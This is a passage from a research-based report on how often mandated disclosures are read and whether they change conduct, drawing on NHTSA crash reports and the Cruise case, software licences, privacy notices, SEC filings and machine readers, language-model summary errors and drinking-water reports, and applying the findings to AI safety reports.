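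The order does not require NHTSA to count the people who open its files or to ask whether the figures changed their opinion of automated vehicles, so the effect of publication on public trust is still unclear. Surveys taken before and after a release could not isolate that effect, because a fatal crash or a new robotaxi service in the same months would also affect the answers. A better test would show some people the raw counts and others the same counts with mileage, and check whether either group trusted the safer company more. Readers of the raw counts in the invented table would probably mistakenly trust B's robotaxis more than A's.

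### What companies objected to

Some objections concerned the definition of a crash, which covers any physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. William Kenton Marsh, the chief executive of Robo Shepherd, argued in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* that "crash" is a loaded term and includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. An example would be another driver hitting a robotaxi that is waiting at a red light.

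NHTSA replied that a broad, objective definition limits the need for companies to make subjective judgements. If companies had to report only the crashes their software caused, they would have to determine the cause themselves, which is what NHTSA wants to investigate. A stationary robotaxi may also have contributed to a crash, for instance by stopping in an unexpected place. The 2025 thresholds already exclude many cases in which another driver causes minor damage to a stationary vehicle.

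The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days to file the most urgent reports. NHTSA refused, saying that a company can send what it knows and update the report later. In response to another request, to exempt Level 2 systems altogether, NHTSA said that reports on those systems had informed numerous investigations.

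The Alliance also questioned NHTSA's estimates of how much work the reports involve. The agency assumes that an engineer, two managers and a lawyer spend a combined two hours on each report. It estimates a total of 19,208 hours a year for the industry, or about 175 hours for each of the 110 companies it expects to be covered. Two hours may be too little for a serious crash. However, NHTSA's total assumes more than 9,000 initial reports a year, while the 1,304 crashes reported in the second half of 2025 amount to a yearly rate of about 2,400. Unless crashes increase steeply, the industry could spend more than seven hours on each one and stay within the estimate.

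### The Cruise crash of October 2023

All these uses depend on companies telling the truth. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

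Cruise employees knew by the next morning that the robotaxi had dragged a person, but the company left this out of its first written reports to NHTSA. Without that detail, the crash looked like bad luck, since another driver had caused the first collision and the robotaxi had little time to react. The dragging pointed to a fault in Cruise's software, which had failed to recognise that the person was under the car.

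Officials discovered the omission because they had other sources. The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned from another government agency that the car had moved again. Cruise maintained that it had played the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded in January 2024 that employees had intended to let regulators see the dragging for themselves, but that nobody had pointed it out. It found that a poor internet connection had interfered with the video in some meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators.

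The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. Cruise stopped its driverless operations across the country within days and then recalled 950 vehicles to change the software. The fines came later and were much less important to a company of that size:

- $112,500 to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, in June 2024
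- $1.5 million to NHTSA in September 2024, for failing to report the crash fully
- $500,000 in November 2024 under an agreement with federal prosecutors, in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The crash and the loss of trust that followed had already set Cruise back badly, but no one can separate the damage the misleading reports did to the company from the damage done by the crash itself.

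A member of the public who read Cruise's first reports could not have known that they left out a fact. That fact belonged in the narrative, one of the three items a company may ask to keep confidential. Officials learned of the omission because there was a video and because two agencies discussed the crash. Frontier AI developers also write their own incident reports, and an AI agent's activity inside a computer system may leave no record outside the companies involved.

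In 2026, some commenters on the order wanted independent verification of the reports. NHTSA rejected the idea because checking each report first would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh. It said it does not rely entirely on company reports and investigates further where appropriate. Further investigation worked for a robotaxi with cameras on a busy city street, but it is less likely to work when a privately owned car leaves an empty road at night and perhaps only the driver and the manufacturer know that driver assistance was on.

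## Software licences and privacy notices

The laws that mandate AI safety reports, hiring audits and crash files do not require anyone to count the readers. Researchers have counted them for software licences, the contracts that set out what a buyer may do with a program and what the seller owes if it fails. They have also run experiments on privacy notices, which tell people what data a company collects about them and who receives it. Companies address both to every customer, and most internet users see them often.

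### How many shoppers open the licence

The best measurement comes from *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), which used records from a panel of American households that had agreed to install a program logging every web page they visited and how long they stayed. From the January 2007 records, the researchers selected visits to companies that offered software on their own websites and posted the licence where shoppers could read it but did not have to.

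The 2009 version of the study covered 66 companies. The version Bakos and colleagues published in 2014 covered 48,154 monthly visitors to 90 companies. In both versions, only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence.

Some people visit a software company's website for a manual or help with a program they already own, so the researchers defined a shopper in three ways. The table gives the 2009 figures for companies that charged for their software, combining each person's visits to a company during the month.

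| Who counts as a shopper | Shoppers | Opened the licence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who viewed at least two pages | 63,272 | 53 | 0.08% |
| Anyone who viewed at least five pages | 40,697 | 49 | 0.12% |
| Anyone who started to pay | 3,534 | 6 | 0.17% |

Even these figures probably overstate reading, because the researchers counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for one second. In the broadest group, half of those who opened a licence left within 30 seconds. The average licence had about 2,300 words, which would take eight to ten minutes to read.

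Visitors to sites that gave software away were more likely to open the licence, perhaps because they suspected a catch, but more than 99% of them did not open it either. Shoppers were also more likely to open the licences of companies with lower revenues, and may have relied on reputation when dealing with larger ones.

Shoppers could have learned about the terms from someone else, so Bakos and colleagues also checked visits to 25 popular consumer and technology websites. Across 148,552 shopping visits, they found three people who had looked at anything about licences on those sites. Two had downloaded a program that scans licences for worrying terms, and the third had seen a reference to a mock licence.

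The records are from 2007, before people bought software through app stores on their phones, and habits may have changed since.

### What logs capture that surveys miss

People report much more reading than the logs record. Bakos and colleagues cite a survey of 147 students in which 60% said they read or skimmed at least part of a standard contract before agreeing to it. In another survey of 92 law students, only 4% of those who shopped online said they generally read such contracts. The results differ partly because the students were asked different questions. Students may also be reluctant to admit to a law professor that they ignore contracts.

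The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) cites a survey of 144 computer security professionals in which fewer than 11% said they always read the privacy policies of websites they visited. Studies cited in a technical report by the team for the British government put the share of people who open terms or privacy policies at anywhere from under 1% to about 20%.

A log records whether a person opened the document before paying and how many seconds it stayed on the screen. The time is essential when a company forces people to open the document, because the share who opened it is then 100%. MeasuringU's *Do Users Read License Agreements?* examined about 2,500 software installations in which every user had to pass through the licence page, and the median time on that page was six seconds.

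Logs do not show whether a reader understood the text, and they miss anyone who printed or saved it to read later. Someone who has bought the same program before may also know the terms already. Even allowing for these gaps, the true readership is unlikely to be large when logs record only one reader in 1,000.

### The time that privacy notices demand

The Behavioural Insights Team found no similar field study of how often people open privacy policies. The evidence comes mainly from experiments, the best known of which is *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016).

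Researchers invented a social network called NameDrop and had 543 people sign up for it. The participants were undergraduates (Sophos News, 2016) who believed they were carrying out a "pre-launch evaluation" of a new site (IBTimes UK). The terms of service allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment.

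A "quick join" option let participants skip the privacy policy, and 74% chose it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would take about half an hour to read. All participants saw the terms of service and spent an average of 51 seconds on that document, which would take about 16 minutes to read. In all, 93% agreed to the terms and 98% missed the absurd clauses.

Participants who rejected the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Reading may have changed their minds, or cautious people may be more likely both to read and to refuse. The participants were also students testing a site for researchers, and they may have assumed that nothing bad could happen to them. The 98% figure therefore cannot be applied directly to people joining a real network, although the logs from real software shoppers make similarly low attention plausible.

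Many participants saw the policies as a nuisance that delayed them in getting to their friends' news. In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) concluded that shorter, clearer policies would not be enough if people had no reason to care about them. He pointed out that millions of Canadians file complicated tax returns because they can get help, and suggested similar services for privacy.

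Reading every privacy policy would also take unreasonably long. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, examined the policies of 75 popular websites. A typical policy had 2,500 words and took ten minutes to read, and the average American visited 1,462 websites a year. Reading each site's policy once would therefore take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day (ABA Journal, *Want to Actually Read Online Privacy Policies?*). Cranor, who studies privacy policies professionally, said she did not spend that long on them herself (Tkacik, 2017, *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*).

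The estimate measures the time needed to read every word, and most people could skim or skip the policies of sites that hold no sensitive data. But it quantifies Ben-Shahar and Schneider's problem of accumulation, since each company can defend a ten-minute policy as reasonable even though reading all the policies would take six working weeks.

People who do not read a privacy notice may still care about privacy. Svirsky's *Privacy and Information Avoidance* reports an experiment in which people who would give up nearly an hour's wages to protect their data gave it away for a small bonus when they could avoid seeing the consequences. They did not do this when choosing between two sums of money. Some people may therefore leave a notice unopened because they expect to dislike what it says.

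### Whether a few readers can protect everyone

Low readership would matter less if a few careful customers could force companies to treat everyone well. Economists call this the informed-minority argument, and Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde applied it to standard contracts in 1979. A seller usually offers all its customers the same contract and cannot tell who has read it. If enough readers would refuse a bad contract, the seller does better by offering everyone a good one.

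How many customers must read the terms to make good ones more profitable depends on what good terms cost the seller. Suppose a program sells at price *p* and, for simplicity, another copy costs nothing to produce. If good terms cost the seller an extra *c* per customer, it earns *p* − *c* from each. If the terms are bad, a share *r* of customers read them and leave, so the seller earns an average of (1 − *r*)*p* per potential customer. Good terms are more profitable only if *r* is greater than *c*/*p*.

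To estimate *c*, Bakos and colleagues looked at technical support, one of the more valuable things a licence can promise. Companies that sold support separately typically charged 25–30% of the program's price for a year of it. The researchers assumed that providing it cost 20% of the program's price, so *r* would have to exceed 20%, about 200 times the readership they observed.

For a $100 program with 1,000 customers, the seller would have to spend $20,000 on support to avoid losing the one or two people who read the licence, which would save only $100 or $200 in sales.

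The calculation is less decisive for terms that cost almost nothing, such as a fairer choice of court for disputes. If such a term costs ten cents on a $100 program, one reader in 1,000 could in theory be enough to make the seller offer it. Bakos and colleagues doubted that a seller would change its contract for so few customers, and noted that the terms buyers value most tend to be expensive.

For disclosure to work, readers also have to act on what they learn. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, found that people who read a software licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the terms were. There were probably too few readers for her to detect a small difference, but the result gives sellers even less reason to worry that one-sided terms will put readers off.

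Software licences may still be fair. Bakos and colleagues cite research showing that many contracts are less harsh than the law allows, which suggests that sellers are under some pressure, perhaps from concern about their reputation or lawsuits. The logs rule out a group of careful shoppers as an important source of that pressure, at least for software sold online in 2007.

### Easier access and simpler wording

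A more prominent link would help if shoppers ignored licences because the links were hard to find. The American Law Institute, which drafts model legal rules, recommended that online sellers make buyers click "I agree" next to the terms. In *Will Increased Disclosure Help?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2011) tested a similar arrangement with the same browsing records, comparing 56 companies that only linked to their licence somewhere on the site with 22 that made buyers click "I agree" beside a link to it.

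Averaged over six ways of counting shoppers, licence readership was 0.36 percentage points higher with an "I agree" button, or one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. Among people who had started to pay, 3 of 205 opened the licence when they had to agree to it, compared with 4 of 2,786 when they did not, but three readers are too few for a precise estimate. The companies had also chosen their own designs, and when Marotta-Wurgler controlled for differences between companies, products and shoppers, the effect disappeared or became slightly negative in the broader groups of shoppers.

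She concluded that shoppers expected to gain too little from reading to justify the effort. A real benefit attracts readers only if they know about it. The software company PC Pitstop hid a reward offer in its licence, and four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000 (*The No-Reading Problem*, 2014, in the Stanford Law Review).

Another possible remedy is to simplify the notice. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested two ways to do this in a survey experiment. One applied the formatting techniques that lawmakers and consumer groups recommend as best practice. The other used warning boxes about the practices people would least expect. According to an earlier draft (2015), the outcomes included people's willingness to disclose personal information. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2016) quoted the researchers' conclusion that "none of the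 simplification techniques help inform respondents or affect their behavior".

Ben-Shahar had already argued that disclosure does not work, so readers might suspect him of finding what he expected. He and Adam Chilton anticipated this and circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data (University of Chicago Law School, *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*), which made it harder to adjust the question or the design to suit the results. But Ben-Shahar (2017) later told Congress that his research showed simpler privacy disclosures would have no effect on consumers or on the companies that collect their data. The experiment tested how individuals respond, so it is weak evidence about companies.

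Joshua Mitts tested warnings about unexpected contract terms, according to Public Citizen's *Joshua Mitts Experiment on Mandatory Disclosure*. Three warnings had almost no effect on which provider people chose, while six made 20–30% fewer people choose the provider concerned. Understanding improved by 9–10% in both cases, so people may have reacted more to the length of the list than to its contents. A rule based on such warnings could punish a company for having more to disclose, even if each problem were minor.

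Short formats have done better in some trials on other subjects, such as mortgages. Marotta-Wurgler thought a brief standard label near the product description, similar to a nutrition label, could only help. Apple and Google now display privacy labels in their app stores, but app developers supply the information themselves, so the labels can be wrong. To judge whether the labels work, researchers need to compare them with what the apps do with people's data and check whether people look at them before installing an app.

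### Which lessons apply to AI safety reports

SB 53's requirement to publish safety reports "clearly and conspicuously" will probably do little to get ordinary chatbot users to read them. Software shoppers were about to spend money and accept a binding contract, yet almost none of them opened it. Chatbot users have less reason to open a technical report about risks to society.

Specialists, by contrast, read safety reports as part of their job. Only a few companies publish these reports, so they do not accumulate as privacy policies do.

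Business customers could form an effective informed minority more easily than software shoppers can, because some businesses spend so much. Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from 1,000 companies and better safety testing would cost it $5 million. If every customer paid the same, the testing would pay for itself only if about 50 of them read the report and were ready to leave over it. If the ten largest paid $1 million each, five of them would be enough.

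Those five customers might not protect everyone else. The argument depends on readers wanting roughly what non-readers want, and on the seller being unable to treat the two groups differently. A bank might care about leaks of its own data and much less about a model that helps a stranger build a weapon. The developer could also give the bank special safeguards and sell its other customers the standard product. A bad software licence mainly harms the person who accepted it, but the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 fall largely on people who are not customers and so cannot put pressure on the developer by refusing to buy.

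A few readers can also have an effect without buying anything. In February 2009 a consumer website noticed that Facebook had changed its terms of use to its users' disadvantage. Major news outlets picked up the story and Facebook revised the terms. Bakos and colleagues pointed out that press coverage would not help customers of the hundreds of obscure software companies whose contracts no newspaper would write about. The leading AI developers are few and famous, so a specialist who finds a problem in one of their safety reports has a much better chance of attracting attention, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

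The documents also differ in legal effect. American courts generally hold buyers to reasonable licence terms they have not read, so the licence can still protect the seller. A safety framework under SB 53 binds the large developer that wrote it, even if no customer has read it.

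## Company filings read by investors and by machines

Company accounts have more professional readers than software licences, which hardly anyone opens. Analysts, fund managers and financial journalists are supposed to study the accounts, and Fung and colleagues rated company financial reporting among the most effective American disclosure systems. The US government publishes logs of requests for these accounts, so researchers can estimate how many people look at them.

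### Who requests an annual report

Companies listed on American stock exchanges must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. It contains the company's accounts, a description of its business and risks, and the managers' discussion of the results. Each company also files a shorter report, the 10-Q, for each of the first three quarters of its financial year. The SEC puts both on EDGAR, a free public website.

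EDGAR's servers record the time of each request, the document requested and the visitor's IP address, a number that identifies a computer or network. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Sets* (2015) page has logs for January 2003 to June 2017 and for May 2020 to June 2025. Logs for the period between are no longer available, and the available logs have gaps.

Loughran and McDonald's *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017) used EDGAR logs from 2003 to 2012 and found that investors requested the average listed company's annual report only 28.4 times immediately after it came out. That count covers the day of filing and the next day, according to a passage quoted in Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports?* (2018). The median company had only nine requests on the day of filing, so a minority of popular companies raised the average.

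To count people, the researchers had to remove programs. According to the University of Notre Dame's *EDGAR Server Log* page, which describes their data, they excluded index pages, web crawlers that identified themselves, and any IP address with 50 or more downloads in a day. Few people would open 50 filings in a day, but this cutoff could also exclude bank staff who share an address. It would also count a program as a person if the program did not identify itself and stopped at 49 downloads.

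Ryans, in *Using the EDGAR log file data set*, compared three ways of telling human users from machines. The methods classified 96% of users the same way, but their counts for a sample of annual reports differed by up to 27%. An error of that size would matter when comparing two companies, but it would be too small to explain the difference between 28 requests and thousands.

EDGAR's logs also miss people who read the accounts elsewhere. Li and Sun, in *Information Acquisition and Expected Returns*, mention companies' own websites, Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg. An analyst with a Bloomberg terminal may have little need for EDGAR, so the count probably leaves out many professionals. Ordinary shareholders may not be reading the accounts on other sites either. According to Advisor Perspectives, General Electric's finance chief said that visitors downloaded the 2013 annual report from the company's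 website only 800 times in a year, although individuals held about 40% of its shares.

Loughran and McDonald concluded that investors generally do not research the companies whose shares they buy. Their count is weaker evidence about how much investors read filings later in the year. Drake, Roulstone and Thornock (2014) examined all EDGAR traffic from 2008 to 2011 in *The Determinants and Consequences of Information Acquisition via EDGAR*. They found that the average user visited only a few times a quarter, while a small group visited almost daily and opened many filings. Activity was higher when a company corrected its earlier accounts, announced its earnings or an acquisition, or had a falling share price.

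Many people therefore seem to use filings for reference, consulting them when something has happened. The same may be true of AI safety reports. A system card that almost nobody opens in its first week could still be useful to a journalist or investigator after an incident.

### How a few readers can inform everyone else

A few readers of company accounts can affect many investors through the share price. Suppose a company's shares trade at $50. A fund finds a lawsuit described deep in the company's annual report and estimates that it will cost the company $2 per share. The fund sells until the price falls to $48. The next buyer pays $48 without having read the report or heard of the lawsuit.

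Several studies suggest that professional readers do bring information into the market:

- *Analyst Information Acquisition via EDGAR* matched visits to analysts' firms. Analysts used EDGAR for 24% of the updates to their estimates, viewing eight filings on average, and those who used it made smaller forecasting errors than their peers.
- Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Sophisticated Investor Attention and Market Reaction to Earnings Announcements*, found that the market was less surprised by a company's earnings when more people had downloaded its filings beforehand.
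- Drake, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Is There Information Content in Information Acquisition?*, found that downloads by hedge funds and investment banks were more closely associated with a company's later performance than downloads by ordinary investors. They were also an early sign of which shares the institutions would hold.
- Drake, Roulstone and Thornock, in *The Informativeness of Stale Financial Disclosures*, linked downloads of old filings to returns and trading volume over the next two hours.

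These findings are mainly correlations. Skilled analysts may read more filings and also make better forecasts for other reasons, and news about a company can cause both downloads and trading.

Information also reaches people through news coverage. In a review of research on financial texts, Nguyen (2026), who works for the asset manager Research Affiliates, cites evidence that pessimistic coverage in the Wall Street Journal predicted short-term falls in share prices. Newspapers also give the reason for concern, which a share price does not show.

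Share prices are a less promising way to convey information about AI safety, because a serious risk to strangers might barely affect the price if investors think the developer will never have to pay for the harm. The fund in the example also has no reason to tell the public what it found, and it earns more if nobody else notices until it has finished selling.

### Changes that investors were slow to notice

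*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) tested whether investors use the text of company filings as well as the headline numbers. Companies repeat much of the previous report's wording, so a substantial rewrite may mean something has changed. The researchers measured how much each company's wording had changed and then followed its share price.

Researchers simulated an investor who bought shares in companies whose reports had changed little and bet against those whose reports had changed a lot. The investor did this by selling borrowed shares, which makes money if the price falls. If real investors had read the reports and understood the changes, prices would have adjusted quickly and the strategy should have earned no unusual return.

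A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Are Investors Inattentive to SEC-Mandated Corporate Reports?*, puts the strategy's gain at 4–7% a year. The most profitable version earned 1.88% a month, or over 22% a year, after adjusting for risk. Changes in annual reports also predicted later earnings, news and bankruptcies, so the text contained useful information. Prices did not react when the reports came out and took months to reflect that information.

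Nguyen, who is not the co-author of *Lazy Prices*, repeated the test on the 1,000 largest American companies with a simple measure called Jaccard similarity. If *A* is the set of different words in last year's filing and *B* is the set in this year's, the similarity is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

For example, if two filings each use 2,000 different words and share 1,600 of them, they use 2,400 different words in total. The similarity is 1,600 ÷ 2,400 = 0.67. A score of 1 means the vocabularies are identical. Word order does not affect the score, and the score does not distinguish good news from bad.

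Every quarter, Nguyen divided the companies into three equal groups by how much the wording of their filings had changed. The table shows how much more shares in the group with the least change earned than shares in the group with the most.

| Test | Period | Difference in annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, as summarised by NBER | 1995–2014 | 4–7% |
| Cohen and colleagues, most profitable version | 1995–2014 | Over 22% |
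| Nguyen, whole period | 1995–2025 | 2.9% |
| Nguyen, last decade | 2015–2025 | 4.1% |

The tests used different companies and methods, so the rows are not exactly comparable. Research Affiliates manages money and has an interest in finding signals that still work. But the last decade of Nguyen's data comes after the data used in *Lazy Prices*, which makes it less likely that the original result was a coincidence.

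Citigroup's annual report is an example of such a change. Its similarity score fell from 0.72 for 2006 to 0.50 for 2007, while the scores of other large American banks rose slightly. Citigroup had dropped a measure of return on risk that it used to feature prominently, merged the results of several businesses and added a section on its exposure to real estate. It filed the report in February 2008 and needed three government rescues within about a year. Nguyen chose the case with hindsight and acknowledges that a single example proves nothing.

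Inattention is the most natural explanation for these results, because a typical annual report has well over 100 pages. NBER notes that the reports were more than six times longer in 2014 than in 1995. Managers also have reasons to disclose bad news quietly. American law partly protects them from lawsuits over failed forecasts if they included suitable warnings, so a company may add a warning to its filing without drawing attention to it.

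Nguyen also suggests that a rewritten report may signal uncertainty, for which investors want a higher return. That explanation seems weaker, because investors would then pay less for the shares at first and earn more later, whereas shares in the companies that changed their reports continued to earn less. A better explanation may be that some investors noticed the changes but found it too expensive to borrow the shares and bet against the companies.

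Comparing the text of filings can reveal problems that a company has reluctantly disclosed but not those it has successfully hidden, and this limit matters for AI safety. Companies that committed fraud, such as Enron and WorldCom, gave little warning in their wording.

### The growth of machine readers

Programs can easily compare thousands of filings, and investment firms have used them for years. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening?* (2020), Cao, Jiang and colleagues counted automated downloads of annual and quarterly reports from EDGAR. These rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%. Five of the ten largest automated downloaders were well-known hedge funds that trade by computer, including Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma.

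These figures depend on how the researchers identified programs. Cao and colleagues counted an IP address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day, and added known web crawlers. The downloads they did not count as automated grew from roughly 560,000 to 47 million. Human readership is unlikely to have grown that much, so many of these downloads probably came from programs that stayed below the limit. Cao and colleagues noted that Loughran and McDonald's stricter rule would classify almost all recent downloads as automated. vLex's *How much is too much, how little is too little?* also reports that, in the Notre Dame study, automated requests rose sharply after 2008 while requests from individuals stayed flat.

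Trading data suggest that many of the programs that downloaded filings also analysed the text, which the downloads alone do not prove. Cao and colleagues used each company's earlier filings to estimate how many automated downloads a new filing would attract. When the estimate was higher by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), the first trade in a profitable direction came 13 to 22 seconds sooner.

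This speed mainly benefited investors who had the programs. After a filing that more machines were expected to read, the gap between traders' buying and selling prices for the share widened by an additional 0.14 percentage points, about 19% of the median gap. Traders may have feared dealing with someone who had already analysed the report. Investors without such programs would then pay slightly more to trade, even though the report was free to everyone.

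### How companies adapted their wording

Companies began to write with these programs in mind. Reports that were expected to have more machine readers had tables and numbers that programs could extract more easily, while the number of other downloads made no clear difference. Some of the general improvement was required, because the SEC phased in a machine-readable format for financial statements between 2009 and 2011.

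Companies also changed their wording. Many programs estimate how negative a report is by counting words that appear on a list of negative words. Researchers had long used a general list from Harvard, but almost three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are not usually negative in finance. In 2011 Loughran and McDonald published a list for financial texts, which became the leading one for such programs.

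Cao and colleagues found that companies with many machine readers started to avoid the words on the new list after 2011, as they would if they were writing for programs. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected automated downloads was associated with about one fewer negative word per 1,000, or 5% of the average number. Use of words on the Harvard list did not fall in a similar way, and the difference in wording between companies with many machine readers and those with few had been stable before 2011.

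Words such as "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined" became less common. The lower counts alone would be weak evidence, because companies may have had fewer accounts to restate. The timing and the comparison between companies are more convincing, though companies with many machine readers could still have differed in some way that the researchers did not measure.

Managers may have adapted their speech as well. Cao and colleagues used software to analyse recordings of calls with investors and found that managers sounded more positive when their companies had more machine readers, even after allowing for how good the earnings were.

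A company that replaces "misstatement" with a milder word changes the score a program gives its filing without changing its accounts. Disclosure has then affected the company's wording, which is not the effect lawmakers usually want. AI developers could do the same if buyers or campaign groups used programs to rate their safety reports. Publishing the rating method would let others check it but would also show developers which words to avoid.

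### Errors in summaries by language models

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are harder to mislead with synonyms than word lists are. They can also answer questions about long documents and put them into plain language. A language model's summary, if accurate, could be the only realistic way for a member of the public to use a technical report.

Recent studies show that AI summaries are often inaccurate. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) gives examples from summaries of research. A summary by Anthropic's Claude gave the number of measures used in a paper as eight, when it was seven. A summary by Google's Gemini listed informativeness and faithfulness as the scores inflated by a bias, when the inflated scores were coherence and conciseness. A reader who had not seen the original would have no reason to doubt either summary on these points.

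*Faithful by Design* (2026) tested clinical trial summaries written for three audiences, including patients. One person scored 51 pairs of outputs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, the second-lowest of six categories, and numerical results were frequently imprecise or wrong. No audience consistently received more faithful summaries than the others. The scores don't measure how often errors occurred, and a second person might have judged some summaries differently.

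Models can also make errors when they combine information. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a test of language models on SEC filings, lists invented trends, unsupported comparisons between companies and failures to deal with conflicting figures. Comparing companies and years is work that most people would want to hand to a program.

A second model can check the summary. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a tool that checks summaries of financial texts for ten kinds of error, including wrong numbers, reversed negatives and missing qualifications. The tool runs OpenAI's GPT-4.1 twice and reports an error if either run finds one. This should catch more mistakes than a single run, but also raise more false alarms.

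Omitting a qualification from a summary of an AI safety report could be especially misleading. If a summary of the GPT-5.3-Codex system card mentioned the high cyber risk but not the condition about long-range autonomy, OpenAI would appear to have broken its framework. If the summary presented the condition as settled, readers would not learn that the framework's wording is disputed.

These studies cover medicine, finance and research papers, so they do not measure how accurately a model would summarise a system card. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes. Users can reduce the risk of being misled by asking the model for the passage behind each claim and checking it in the original, which takes far less time than reading the whole report.

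### How far machine reading solves the problem of length

Software makes long documents much easier to search and compare. For example, a program could compare each new version of an AI safety framework with the previous one and flag every weakened commitment for a specialist to review.

The history of company filings suggests that people may not use information even when machines can read it easily. Automated downloads were already common by 2015, yet the price effect in Nguyen's test was larger over the following decade than over the whole period. Nguyen expects the effect to persist as language models improve, partly because companies will still have reasons to disclose bad news quietly. Nguyen accepts, however, that it would shrink if AI systems read every filing and controlled almost all investment.

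Regulators can also reduce the burden of disclosure by requiring fewer reports. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly. Of more than 170,000 original comment letters, 99.5% opposed the plan, according to a tracker cited in *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* (Roland, 2026). People who send comments are not a representative sample, but the letters show that people may object to losing a disclosure even when few people read it. Some commenters may rely on analysts who read the reports, or want the reports to be available when something goes wrong.

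Length is only part of the difficulty with AI safety reports. A program cannot recover test settings that a developer left out or confirm that an internal test took place. Many users would probably ask the developer's own chatbot to explain its report. The developer would then control both the report and the summary, so an independent program would be safer.

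## Drinking-water reports and restaurant hygiene grades

Two American public-health disclosures help to show whether organisations behave better because they have to publish, which researchers cannot learn by counting readers, as they have done for software licences and company filings. Water utilities had reported violations to the authorities for years before they had to tell their customers, and Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before the results were posted in their windows. Researchers could therefore compare conduct before and after publication.

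### The yearly water report

In 1996 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act to make every community water system produce a yearly "consumer confidence report". According to Bennear and Olmstead's *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, the report must name the source of the water and list any contaminants the utility has detected, even at legal levels, and any violations of drinking-water standards. Utilities issued the first reports in 1999, covering violations from 1998.

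The utility's size determines how it must deliver the report. The table gives the original rules and each group's share of the 46,900 utilities studied by Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*

| People served | Share of utilities | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 55% | Tell customers that the report is available on request |
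| 501 to 9,999 | 36% | Publish it, for example in a local newspaper |
| 10,000 to 99,999 | 8% | Mail it to customers |
| 100,000 or more | 1% | Mail it and post it online |

Since 2013 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has let utilities post the report online instead of mailing it, if they mail every customer a notice of where to find it. In 2024 the EPA revised the rule to require utilities serving 10,000 or more people to send reports twice a year, starting in 2027.

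The research on utilities' conduct did not measure how many customers opened or remembered a report, or whether they could understand it. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil directed, concluded that the reports had improved little in scope, quality or use over the years, despite expert advice. Customers have limited use for the reports because almost every utility is the only supplier in its area.

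### Violations before and after the first reports

*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) covers 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. It compares utilities serving at least 10,000 people, which had to mail their reports, with smaller ones, which only had to make theirs available.

Violations might have fallen after the law took effect because water treatment was improving generally, so the researchers measured how much more they fell among large utilities than among small ones. Large utilities can spread the cost of treatment over more households, so the researchers also allowed for gradual differences by size and looked for a distinct change at the mailing threshold.

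Before 1998, the large Massachusetts utilities each averaged about one violation every two years. Bennear and Olmstead estimated that mailing the reports reduced their total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%. The drop in total violations amounts to roughly one fewer per utility every five to seven years.

The national study covered 1990 to 2001. Baker and colleagues matched each utility above a size threshold with one below it, based on region, ownership, water source and past violations. After the law took effect, health-based violations fell by 0.023 per utility per year among utilities with more than 500 customers and rose by about 0.016 among the matched smaller ones. The difference of 0.039 is about a third of the larger utilities' yearly average of 0.119 violations.

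For a single utility, that means one fewer violation every 26 years or so. Across the 21,000 utilities above the threshold, it would mean about 800 fewer a year.

The researchers checked whether the two groups were already diverging by testing false start dates for the law in 1994, 1995, 1996 and 1997. They found no effect for any of these false dates. The real effect appeared in 1998 and stayed roughly constant until the data ended in 2001, although Fung, Graham and Weil had predicted that it would fade because few citizens' groups would take up the issue.

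No customer received a report until 1999, but utilities seem to have already improved during the first year whose violations they would have to publish.

The effect of the delivery method is much less certain. When Baker and colleagues tested each threshold separately, mailing had no significant effect but online posting did. When they put all the thresholds in one model, mailing had a small additional effect and online posting had none. They concluded that having to disclose probably matters more than how the report reaches customers. If so, a second mailing each year may do little to change utilities' conduct, though it could still reach more people.

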